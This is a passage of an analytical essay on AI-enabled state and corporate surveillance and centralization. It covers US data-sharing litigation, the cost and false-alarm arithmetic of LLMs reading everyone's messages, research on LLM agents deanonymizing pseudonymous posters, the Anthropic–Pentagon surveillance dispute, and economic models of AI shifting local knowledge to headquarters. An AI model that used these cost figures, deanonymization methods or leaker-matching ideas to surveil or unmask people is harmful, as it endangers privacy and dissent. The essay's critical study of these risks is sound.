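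On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expansion. She ruled that it broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had known their citizenship data were unreliable. The government could appeal, and the Justice Department told NPR that it would keep defending the use of SAVE to verify citizenship, according to OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026).

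### Tax addresses for immigration officers

In 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, agreed on a process for sharing home addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE then sent a file listing about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 addresses, just under 4% of the number requested. The IRS found nine tenths of them by matching names and taxpayer numbers.

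The law allows the IRS to share an address for a criminal investigation, but ICE's request must include the taxpayer's address. The IRS's procedure checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could be a zip code. Some of the addresses ICE supplied read "Unknown Address" or had no street. The IRS estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed.

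The law also limits disclosure to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. If officials follow the rule, the number of addresses an agency can obtain depends on how many investigators it has working on cases. In effect, Congress tied disclosure to staffing so that the government could not search tax records in bulk.

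The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, refused in February to block the agreement because it found that the law probably allows the IRS to share addresses if the request is valid. But in November 2025 a lower court had stopped the procedure the agencies actually used, and another panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision on September 8, 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the practice "automates the review of millions of records", according to Nate Raymond of Reuters. The court also reminded officials that they could face criminal penalties for willfully disclosing tax information, according to FedScoop.

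In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and DHS from using the addresses they had already received. The government appealed, and the Congressional Research Service listed a hearing for October 7.

### Health, welfare and Social Security files

Other attempts to stop data sharing have had mixed results. A federal judge in California limited how immigration enforcement could use records from Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he then ordered 22 states and the federal government to agree on what the limits covered, because he was unsure how they applied to immigrants brought to the country as children.

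A New York judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS, finding that the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. In Washington, Judge James Boasberg also let DHS keep its access to data on families receiving welfare, as Moore (2026) reports in *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access*.

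The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created to cut spending, sought access to many agencies' files. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Private companies supply some of the software for working with such data. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir, an American data-analysis company, a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help ICE select people for arrest and track their cases through to deportation.

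Congress has responded to the data sharing mostly by asking questions. Eight senators wrote to the IRS and DHS about the tax disclosures, a House committee questioned the head of the IRS, and one member introduced a resolution demanding documents. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus says that 115 members of Congress supported the taxpayers' side in the appeal. As of mid-September 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed no new law on the subject. The judges who stopped data sharing relied largely on laws passed by earlier Congresses, including limits on tax disclosures enacted after the Watergate scandal.

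### What the law changed

The American programs differ greatly from the Xinjiang platform. Xinjiang's police collected data on the whole population and used it to help send people to camps without trial, often for legal behavior. SAVE checked citizenship, and the IRS searched for the addresses of people ICE had already listed. Wrongly losing a voter registration is serious, but far less so than being detained for having a relative abroad.

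The people affected also had very different ways to resist. Human Rights Watch writes that the police in China answer only to the Communist Party, and that residents can hardly find out what the government knows about them. In the United States, voters' groups and taxpayers' advocates obtained internal records, and judges ordered agencies to stop. Human Rights Watch warns that surveillance can also erode democracies, but says independent courts, privacy laws and a free press help expose and check it.

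These checks took time. In November 2025 Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the expanded SAVE because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. By the time she struck it down, it had been running for 13 months and states had removed citizens from their voter lists. The IRS had likewise sent ICE the addresses in the summer of 2025, before any court intervened, and officials who had seen them would still know them even if a judge later barred their use.

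## Language models that read everyone's messages and files

The joined records in Xinjiang and the United States mostly held facts that fit on a form, such as an address or a visit to a gas station. People express their opinions, plans and friendships in sentences, and until recently a government that intercepted those sentences needed somebody to read them. Computers could search for words, but a search for "strike" also finds messages about baseball and misses messages from workers who agree to "all be sick on Monday". A language model can answer a question, such as whether someone is trying to organize a protest, for every person whose messages it is given.

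### The Stasi's readers

By 1988 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that later kept its records. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so there was roughly one employee or informer for every 57 people. Xinjiang's home visits took about one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims, so three decades of progress in computing had not obviously reduced the labor surveillance required.

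The Stasi kept files on about 5.6 million people, and its archive holds 111 kilometers of material, according to WordDisk's *Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records*. An officer who knew a person's name could look up their file, but officers could search the paper files only by the headings a clerk had put in an index. To find everyone who had complained about a coffee shortage, they would have had to reread the files. Even at an hour per file, that would have taken the entire full-time staff about a week and a half.

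The Stasi's leaders also had a principal-agent problem. An informer could invent a story about a rival, and the officer who handled him could pass it on to look productive. The leaders could check a few reports, but checking them all would have required another organization as large as the Stasi.

### What it costs to read everything

AI companies charge by the token, a word fragment that averages about three quarters of an English word. If 50 million people each produce 5,000 tokens a day in messages, emails and documents, a model could read all 250 billion tokens for $25,000 a day at a price of $0.10 per million.

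A person reading 250 words a minute would take 15 minutes to read one citizen's daily output. In a country of 50 million, reading everyone's would take almost 1.6 million people working eight hours a day. If that country's secret police had as many employees and informers per head of population as East Germany's, they would number about 875,000.

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its three flagship models. The table shows how much it would cost to have each of the three read everything and write a 100-token note on each person.

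| Model | Reading, per day | Notes, per day | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $25,000 | $2,500 | $10 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $500,000 | $50,000 | $201 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $1 billion |

Even the most expensive model would cost about $20 per citizen per year, and the cheapest about 20 cents. OpenAI also halves the price of Astra for customers who submit work in batches and wait for the results. Prices have been falling quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80% to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Using Luna to read the same day's text would have cost about $250,000 before that cut and $50,000 after it.

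These figures leave out a lot. The government first has to get the messages, by tapping networks or forcing companies to hand them over, and then store them. It also has to transcribe phone calls. A model that reasons at length before answering produces many more tokens than one that only writes a short note. One day's messages may also make little sense without earlier ones, and rereading the past month every day would multiply the cost of reading by 30. The largest omission is the police needed to visit, question and arrest people.

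The model costs the same per person in a town of 5,000 as in a country of 50 million. In this it resembles the insurance company's cheaper clerks, who saved money without changing the best size for the firm. The model affects scale by reducing the need for supervision. If each manager directs ten people, 1.6 million human readers need about 174,000 managers in six layers. One office could run the model without those layers and the errors they add. The office could also ask the model for the hundred most serious cases, or for a count of complaints by district, which would let it follow the affairs of more places.

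### False alarms

Suppose the government is looking for 5,000 of the 50 million people, and the model classifies 99% of targets and 99% of everyone else correctly. It finds 4,950 of the targets, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,995,000 people, which is almost half a million. Only about 1% of the people it flags are targets.

The obvious remedy is to read the flagged people's messages again. The table shows what happens if the second reading is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first reading's, and what happens if it repeats half of the first reading's false alarms.

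| Method | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Targets as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 4,950 | 499,950 | 1% |
| Second reading with independent errors | 4,901 | 5,000 | 49% |
| Second reading that repeats half the false alarms | 4,901 | 249,975 | 2% |

A second reading would be cheap, at about $28,000 for Astra to reread everyone Luna had flagged. But a model that rereads the same words will probably repeat its errors, such as mistaking a crime novelist's research for a plot. A different model may help more, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models may both misread an unfamiliar dialect or a private joke. Bank records or an interview would be a better check because they contain new information.

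If the government read everyone's messages every day, and each innocent person had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each day, about 97% of innocent people would be flagged at least once in a year. If the errors instead depended mostly on how a person writes, the false alarms would fall on the same people repeatedly.

A government can also set a stricter threshold. If the model flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 and still caught half of the targets, the list would have 2,500 targets and 500 innocent people. That would suit a police force with few officers that could tolerate missing the other half of the targets.

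False alarms limit a government only if it objects to detaining innocent people. Half a million people is 1% of this imaginary country, whereas the highest credible estimates for Xinjiang's camps come to nearly 8% of the region's Turkic Muslims. A ruler willing to detain people on that scale could detain everyone on the list. Innocent people would still have a reason to obey, because obeying would keep their chance of being flagged at 1%, compared with 99% for real opponents. Because nobody would know exactly which words had triggered a flag, many people would avoid politics altogether.

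### Names from anonymous posts

Governments may also want to know who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from their pseudonymous posts. For one experiment, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to identify each person.

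The agent identified 226 of them correctly, or 67%. It named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest, so about 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agents identified 25% to 52%, and 72% to 90% of their answers were right.

These people were easier to find than most. They had linked their accounts publicly, so they may not have cared much about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues warn that the success rate would probably be lower for ordinary users. The researchers also tried a more realistic case, using interviews with scientists about their use of AI that Anthropic, an AI company, had published in partly redacted form. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine correctly and misidentified two. The researchers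 are less sure of this result because they had to judge the matches themselves.

Older methods of matching accounts needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings. In a larger test, the researchers linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and required 99% of each method's answers to be right. An adapted older method found 0.1% of the matches, while their own method, which used language models, found 45.1%. At the same standard, the models found only 2.8% of matches when linking the same person's accounts across different film forums on Reddit.

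Earlier work cited by Lermen and colleagues found that models can also infer personal attributes from forum posts. A mention of a school holiday and a local bus route may be enough to suggest where somebody lives. Lermen and colleagues think models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. Models cost less, however. A police force would not spend an investigator's afternoon on every anonymous complaint about a mayor, but at $1 to $4 per account, it could use a model to try to name the people behind 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000.

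Many of those names would be wrong if most of the authors had no public profile to find. If only 100 of the 10,000 had one, then at the rates in the Hacker News experiment, the agent would correctly name 67 of those 100. It would also give a wrong name for about 7% of the authors without one, and so wrongly accuse more than 700 people. Lermen and colleagues also note that a larger share of names will be wrong when matches are rare, although they expect a well-calibrated attacker to make fewer wrong guesses by declining to answer more often.

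### Reading employees' messages

A company can start reading messages and files more easily than a government can, because it usually owns the accounts its employees write from. If 100,000 employees each produce 5,000 tokens a day, GPT-6 Luna could read a day's writing for $50 and Astra could read it for $5,000. A head office could ask which branches are hiding late orders, which managers are distrusted by their staff, or who is talking about forming a union.

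A model that reads everything employees write meets Calvo and Wellisz's condition that employees cannot tell when someone is checking them, but only for written work. It cannot detect a conversation in the parking lot or a badly fitted pipe, so it would help headquarters more at a bank than at a building firm.

False alarms would be a smaller problem for an employer looking for common behavior than for one looking for rare behavior. If 100 of the 100,000 employees are stealing and the model is right 99% of the time, about 9% of the people it flags are thieves. If 10,000 are quietly ignoring a new sales policy, about 92% of the people it flags are ignoring it. This kind of monitoring is therefore better suited to enforcing everyday obedience than to catching rare criminals.

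Companies might then delegate less, as American trucking firms did once they had on-board computers. A head office that could follow a branch's emails might start to overrule decisions it used to learn about a month later, if at all.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute reached the courts in 2026 over whether the American government could use AI to watch its own citizens. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, let it use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

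In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that "lawful" offered too little protection because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could automatically combine them into a full picture of each person's life, for the whole population. Amodei also warned the department by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

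The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other companies would never hold "any veto power" over the department. One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception.

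On surveillance, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide what was acceptable. If existing law already banned everything Anthropic feared, its clause would have placed few new limits on the department. But if the law allowed some of it, a private company would have been able to forbid surveillance that Congress had not banned.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

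Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, the judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 ruled that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

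The litigation concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so it did not settle whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. The California judge wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the court could not answer that policy question in this case. Everyone involved, including Anthropic, agreed that the Department of War could stop using Claude and find another vendor.

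The California case also showed that the disputed clause could have done little on its own. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude, enforce the restrictions technically or shut the model down once it is in use. If officials had used Claude to go through Americans' private data, the company would not have known unless somebody told it.

Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows "all lawful purposes" and originally ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the government had long stretched what counts as legal to cover sweeping surveillance programs.

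On March 2 OpenAI announced stronger wording that bars the department from intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance, including with personal data the department has bought. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left legitimate questions about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, and that people should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

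OpenAI has more ways to check how its models are used than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, with filters that the company controls and can update, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. However, the new clause bans only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, so the department could argue that the ban doesn't cover information about Americans collected by accident or a search with some other stated purpose.

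The Stasi depended on some 280,000 people, any of whom could warn a neighbor or write an uninformative report. A government using language models needs far fewer people to read messages, but it needs a supplier for the models. One supplier's refusal made the issue public and may have helped bring about OpenAI's stronger clause, but the department still had a model to use. A government could also avoid suppliers' conditions by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

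### Encryption, silence and watching officials

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble it. If a government taps the network or orders the messaging company to hand over its data, it can't get messages that a model can read. It can still seize a phone, hack it or persuade one member of a group chat to share the messages, but each method takes effort for every target. Encryption therefore protects people better against a government reading everyone's messages at once than against one investigating a single suspect.

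Encryption protects only the content of messages, however. Public posts, purchases and work emails often remain readable, as do the location records that the government can buy. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. A government could also require phones to carry software that reads messages before they are encrypted, so encryption works only as long as the law allows people to use phones without that software.

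People who expect a model to read their messages may also stop writing what they think. If 4,500 of the 5,000 targets wrote nothing revealing, the model would still flag half a million innocent people, and only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a target. The ruler would also know less about everyone else. A model that counts complaints about food prices is useless if people have learned to write praise instead, as Chinese administrators learned to doctor their growth figures. Companies face the same problem if employees speak frankly only in person.

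Still, a ruler may want people to stay silent. Organizers who are afraid to write to strangers can recruit only people they meet, so their movement grows slowly even if the police never identify them. Self-censorship hampers a ruler who uses surveillance to learn about the public much more than one who uses it to keep the public quiet.

Citizens can use the same models to watch officials. If a newspaper obtained ten million pages of government contracts, GPT-6 Luna could search them for firms that share an address with a minister's relatives. At 500 tokens a page, reading them all would cost $500. Reporters without a large staff could never have read that much. Local officials may also find corruption harder to hide, because it leaves traces in many documents and a model can read them all.

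But citizens can have the same model as the state without having the same records. The police can demand private messages, while the public mostly gets what officials publish, what courts order them to release and what insiders leak. The public learned of the Xinjiang police's weekly totals from leaked bulletins, and of Amodei's emails because Anthropic sued. Models may make leaks rarer, since a ministry could compare an anonymous account's posts with everything its employees have written to find a leaker. A false match would matter less to the ministry than to the employee, and his dismissal would warn other employees not to leak even if he wasn't the source.

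## AI that moves local knowledge to headquarters

A head office that reads every email still learns only what people have written down. A café manager may know that the nearby school closes early on Fridays, that one baker needs watching, and which regulars will leave if the line is too long. As long as only she has this tacit knowledge, headquarters has a good reason to let her make the decisions that depend on it.

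### Hayek's knowledge problem

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on local knowledge. Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners could not choose rationally without market prices for machinery and other capital goods. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had replied that a planning board could set the prices itself and adjust them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared.

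Hayek objected that this answer assumed the planners already had the information they needed, when each person has only fragments of it, some of which contradict one another. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that collecting the fragments is only part of the difficulty, because much of this knowledge is tacit or depends on the local situation. It also goes out of date, so planners could gather it and still act too late.

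Hayek thought prices let people coordinate without gathering the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, without having to know why it became scarce. But inside a company, people mostly follow instructions rather than prices, so headquarters must either leave decisions to those who know the local facts or find a way to learn those facts.

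### A model of two cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI will increasingly move local knowledge to headquarters. Its model uses the economic theory of property rights, in which the owner of an asset decides whatever contracts leave open and can keep the asset if negotiations break down. Ownership therefore affects how hard people work at things no contract can specify, such as learning what people in a neighborhood like to eat.

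Two numbers in the model describe the business. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters runs several cafés together. For example, headquarters might copy her most popular sandwich in another café. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters.

Suppose an extra day spent studying local tastes is worth $60 when the manager works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. With α at 0.2, the same day is worth $12 when she runs the café alone. With λ at 2, it is worth $120 when headquarters runs both cafés together.

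Brynjolfsson and Hitzig split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average of what they add across all the orders in which the parties could join the business. A headquarters and two managers can join in six orders. In three of them, this manager joins before headquarters and works alone. In one, she joins right after headquarters, before the other manager. In the other two, she joins last, and the table leaves out what she adds then, which does not depend on who owns the cafés.

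| Arrangement | What she gets from the extra day |
|---|---|
| Managers own the cafés | $60/6 + $12/2 = $16 |
| Headquarters owns the cafés, but managers keep their knowledge | $60/6 = $10 |
| Headquarters has both the cafés and the knowledge | $120/6 = $20 |

If managers keep their knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning the cafés. When only one manager has joined, headquarters still cannot run the other café, so λ has no effect until everyone has joined. Once headquarters owns her café, a manager can no longer fall back on running it alone, so she has less reason to study local tastes. Under these conditions local ownership always does better, which is the model's version of Hayek's argument.

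Once headquarters also has the knowledge, it can coordinate both cafés, and her extra day is worth more than when she owned one café. With two cafés, central ownership does better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 here. It may also do better at a lower λ, because a headquarters that owns the cafés has more reason to invest in them.

### How knowledge could leave the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make local knowledge transferable in several ways. It can turn paper records into searchable data, learn tacit skills from recordings of skilled people at work, and find patterns that nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments.

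The software at Mrs. Fields could apply only rules that somebody had managed to state, but a machine-learning model can learn from examples. If a café records the weather, the day of the week, its sales and how much the manager baked, then after several hundred mornings a model may be able to predict how much she would bake and whether it would sell, without her having to explain how she decides. Headquarters can then use the model in other cafés at almost no extra cost.

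Some of the local knowledge Hayek described is already recorded as data. He mentioned people who know about half-empty shipments or surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that a distant head office with detailed sales data, such as Walmart's, can now know such things better than a shopkeeper.

### How many branches a center can handle

Even with all this knowledge, headquarters might not have time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N branches and let headquarters process only K of them in each round of decisions. If all the branches are alike, central ownership does better when

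λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

The formula compares the totals under two ownership arrangements. If headquarters owns everything, each of the K branches it can process contributes λ, and the others contribute nothing. If managers own the branches, each of the N branches contributes 1, plus an amount that reflects what its manager could do alone. For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold depends on K as follows.

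| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ | What $60 of local value must become |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | $722 |
| 50 | 2.4 | $144 |
| 100 | 1.2 | $72 |

A λ of 12 is hard to imagine in a café chain, but a λ of 1.5 is plausible. At that value, central ownership does better once headquarters can process information from 81 of the 100 cafés. The chain could reach that point because headquarters started using a better AI model, even if nothing about the cafés changed.

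Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that in 2025 AI models could already take in several hundred to about two thousand pages at once. Search tools also let models find relevant facts in much larger collections. If such tools raise K, they are scale-enabling in this model. If a chain grows from 100 cafés to 200 while K stays at 100, its threshold doubles to 2.4. K has to grow as fast as the chain to keep the threshold at 1.2.

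### Which assumptions matter

The threshold of 12 comes largely from assuming that headquarters owns either every café or none, and that a café it owns but cannot process adds nothing. A real chain could own ten cafés and franchise the other 90, or own all 100 and let most managers decide for themselves. If headquarters could buy only the cafés it can process, the same comparison would give a threshold of about 1.2 per café, regardless of K, and K would determine how many cafés it should own. In slides about the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) describe the effect as gradual, with more knowledge moving to the center as K rises.

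The model also uses the same λ no matter which branches headquarters combines or how many. But two cafés that could share a bakery have more to gain from coordination than two at opposite ends of the country. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that a single λ is a strong assumption, and suggest treating λ as a minimum. But if most of the gain came from a few neighboring cafés, that would be a reason to combine only those few rather than put the whole chain under one owner.

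Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make another simplification, which matters only when there are more than two branches. When headquarters has reached deals with some managers but not all, they value each manager's effort as if hers were the only deal. In practice, a headquarters that had signed up 60 independent owners could already coordinate their 60 cafés, and the owners would share in the gain without giving up their property. Accounting for this would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

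In the model, AI raises K and makes local knowledge transferable, but it doesn't change α. If AI also helped managers run their cafés without headquarters, α would rise. With λ at 1.5 and headquarters able to process all 100 cafés, the condition for central ownership no longer holds once α reaches about 0.5.

### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb doubts that the important tacit knowledge is always in the branches. A franchise company knows much more than its franchisees about marketing and supply chains, while much of what a franchisee does is already written down in the company's manual. If AI can turn tacit knowledge into something people can copy, franchisees could get headquarters' knowledge too. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock with methods that used to require a large company, and might no longer need the franchise.

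Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to the branches, but they argue that central ownership still does better if the branches depend heavily on one another. This is plausible for a delivery network, where one late truck can disrupt several depots. It is less convincing for hairdressers, who may use the same booking software but have little else to coordinate.

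Goldfarb also argues that one person with AI could do what used to take a department. He cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. In the café model, this would raise α. Small firms can also share services without sharing an owner. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace or Shopify get payments, logistics and analytics from the platform but decide for themselves what to sell.

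Those sellers still depend on rules that the platform can change. A platform that can raise its fees or hide a seller's products has some power over the seller without owning the business. It can leave everyday decisions to sellers while keeping the most important ones at the center.

Goldfarb also argues that access to AI may spread quickly. By late 2024, about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, and he says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely. He adds that wide access depends on competition and regulation, and would also help people who want to carry out cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

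A branch and its headquarters can learn different things from the same AI model. In a chain of 100 cafés, headquarters can train or prompt the model with records from every café, while each manager has only her own café's records. Wide access to the model favors the branches if most of the benefit comes from its general abilities, but headquarters has the advantage if most of the benefit comes from comparing branches.

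OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects AI to allow a company with only one employee to be worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this as a sign of centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could mean the opposite. A company with one employee is as centralized as a company can be, but an economy with thousands of them might be less centralized than today's.

Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of one firm. A café chain can look up the price of flour, which reflects the choices of farmers, millers and other bakers, but a planner running the entire economy would have no outside market to consult. So even if AI let a headquarters run 100 cafés better than their managers could, a government might still be unable to run every business in a country.

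### Rare cases, delay and law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several situations in which decisions might stay local. A model that learns from records does best with common situations. Its records may include thousands of rainy Mondays but no burst water main on the day of a street festival. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig thought people still handled rare cases better, for example in medical diagnosis, and could often learn from fewer examples. They expect AI to improve at both, which would leave fewer decisions that need a person on the spot.

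Communication delays would matter even if AI made every decision. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. Traders put their computers next to stock exchanges because milliseconds count. In both cases, decisions have to be made nearby, but they can follow rules that headquarters wrote. A café rarely needs an answer in less than a second, so delays would rarely be a reason to leave a decision to its manager.

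Laws can also keep decisions local. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy laws can stop companies from combining data, and licensing rules can require a pilot or a doctor to make the final decision. People may also prefer a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think all these exceptions would cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improved. They add that the decline might not be steady, because local decisions are especially useful when conditions change quickly.

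### Reasons to hide what you know

Unlike the café manager in the model, a real manager can often decide whether headquarters learns what she knows. She may suspect that headquarters will pay her less or replace her with somebody cheaper once it has trained an AI on her choices. She could therefore keep her best suppliers' phone numbers to herself, or leave the reasons for her decisions out of the records.

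A café manager may also distort what she reports. Suppose each café needs ten employees, and headquarters assigns staff according to the demand that managers predict. A manager who exaggerates demand by 30% gets 13. If headquarters notices and cuts every café's allocation by 23%, the exaggerators get the ten they need, but an honest manager gets fewer than eight and will probably start exaggerating the next year.

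Data that managers do not write themselves would help headquarters. A cash register records what a café sold, whatever its manager predicted. But headquarters would still depend on people to learn how many customers left because the line was too long, or whether a baker is about to quit. AI agents running the branches might report more honestly than human managers, but only if they shared headquarters' aims.

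A computer experiment on central planning shows how hard it is to test for dishonest reporting. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated economies with 150 industries and compared a planner with two kinds of market. He scored each on a combined measure of problems such as unmet needs, inequality and corruption (lower is better). The planner averaged 0.10 in the main runs, while the markets averaged 0.27 and 0.31.

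Fernández Salguero does not regard this as evidence that planning works better. The planner could use a table showing what each industry needed from every other, but the market firms did not use it. In a typical run of the market version, about 41% of industries had no firms. He also assumed in advance that the planner would not violate people's rights.

In a separate test, he found that exaggerating in their reports left firms worse off on average than reporting honestly. But the test covered only one kind of exaggeration and one system of audits and penalties, so firms that lied in other ways, or agreed to lie together, might still have gained. The planner's information about demand contained random errors, which a computer can partly average out, but deliberate errors are much harder to correct.

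### Firms that adopted AI

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Most of this increase happened before modern AI, so it is at best evidence about earlier information technology. The increase also doesn't show whether store managers lost authority.

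More direct evidence comes from *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), which used employees' online résumés to estimate the number of layers in American public companies from 2016 to 2023. Few companies publish a full organization chart, so Ewens and Giroud inferred rank from how people moved between jobs. If analysts at a company often become associates but associates rarely become analysts, the associates probably rank higher. An algorithm then grouped jobs of similar rank into layers.

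They compared changes in the number of layers with changes in the share of a company's job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Among 1,491 companies, a rise of five percentage points in that share went with about 3% fewer layers, which is less than a third of a layer in a company with ten.

The result has the same direction on four measures of AI adoption, but it is significant only at the 10% level, so the data don't clearly rule out no effect. Ewens and Giroud say their tests had little statistical power because the number of layers in a company rarely changes much. Companies may also have reorganized for other reasons while they were hiring AI specialists.

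The estimates of how many layers companies have are uncertain. Ewens and Giroud put the average at ten in the October 2025 version of their paper, but at six in a revision that used résumés from 18.1 million employees instead of seven million. They still find that companies became flatter after adopting AI, and changes within a company may be easier to measure than the exact number of layers. But the change they find is a fraction of a layer, and it deserves caution because their estimate of the average shifted by four layers between versions.

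*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) examines how the shares of junior, middle and senior employees changed between 2010 and 2018 as firms hired more AI specialists. The sample had 1,218 firms, according to Van Reenen (2022), who discussed the paper at a conference. It left out technology companies, which often make AI rather than just use it.

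When a firm's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than other firms', its share of junior employees rose by 1.6%, while its shares of middle and senior managers fell by 0.8% and 0.7%. A firm's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it later invested in AI, so firms that were already flat do not seem to have been more likely to adopt it. But something else, such as a change of strategy, could have caused both the hiring of AI workers and the reorganization.

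The same firms also hired more people with degrees and fewer without a college education. Babina and colleagues suggest that AI made knowledge easier to get, so employees at every level could solve more problems themselves. If so, AI moved knowledge down to the people doing the work, much as ERP did in the factories in the European and American survey. This is nearly the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict.

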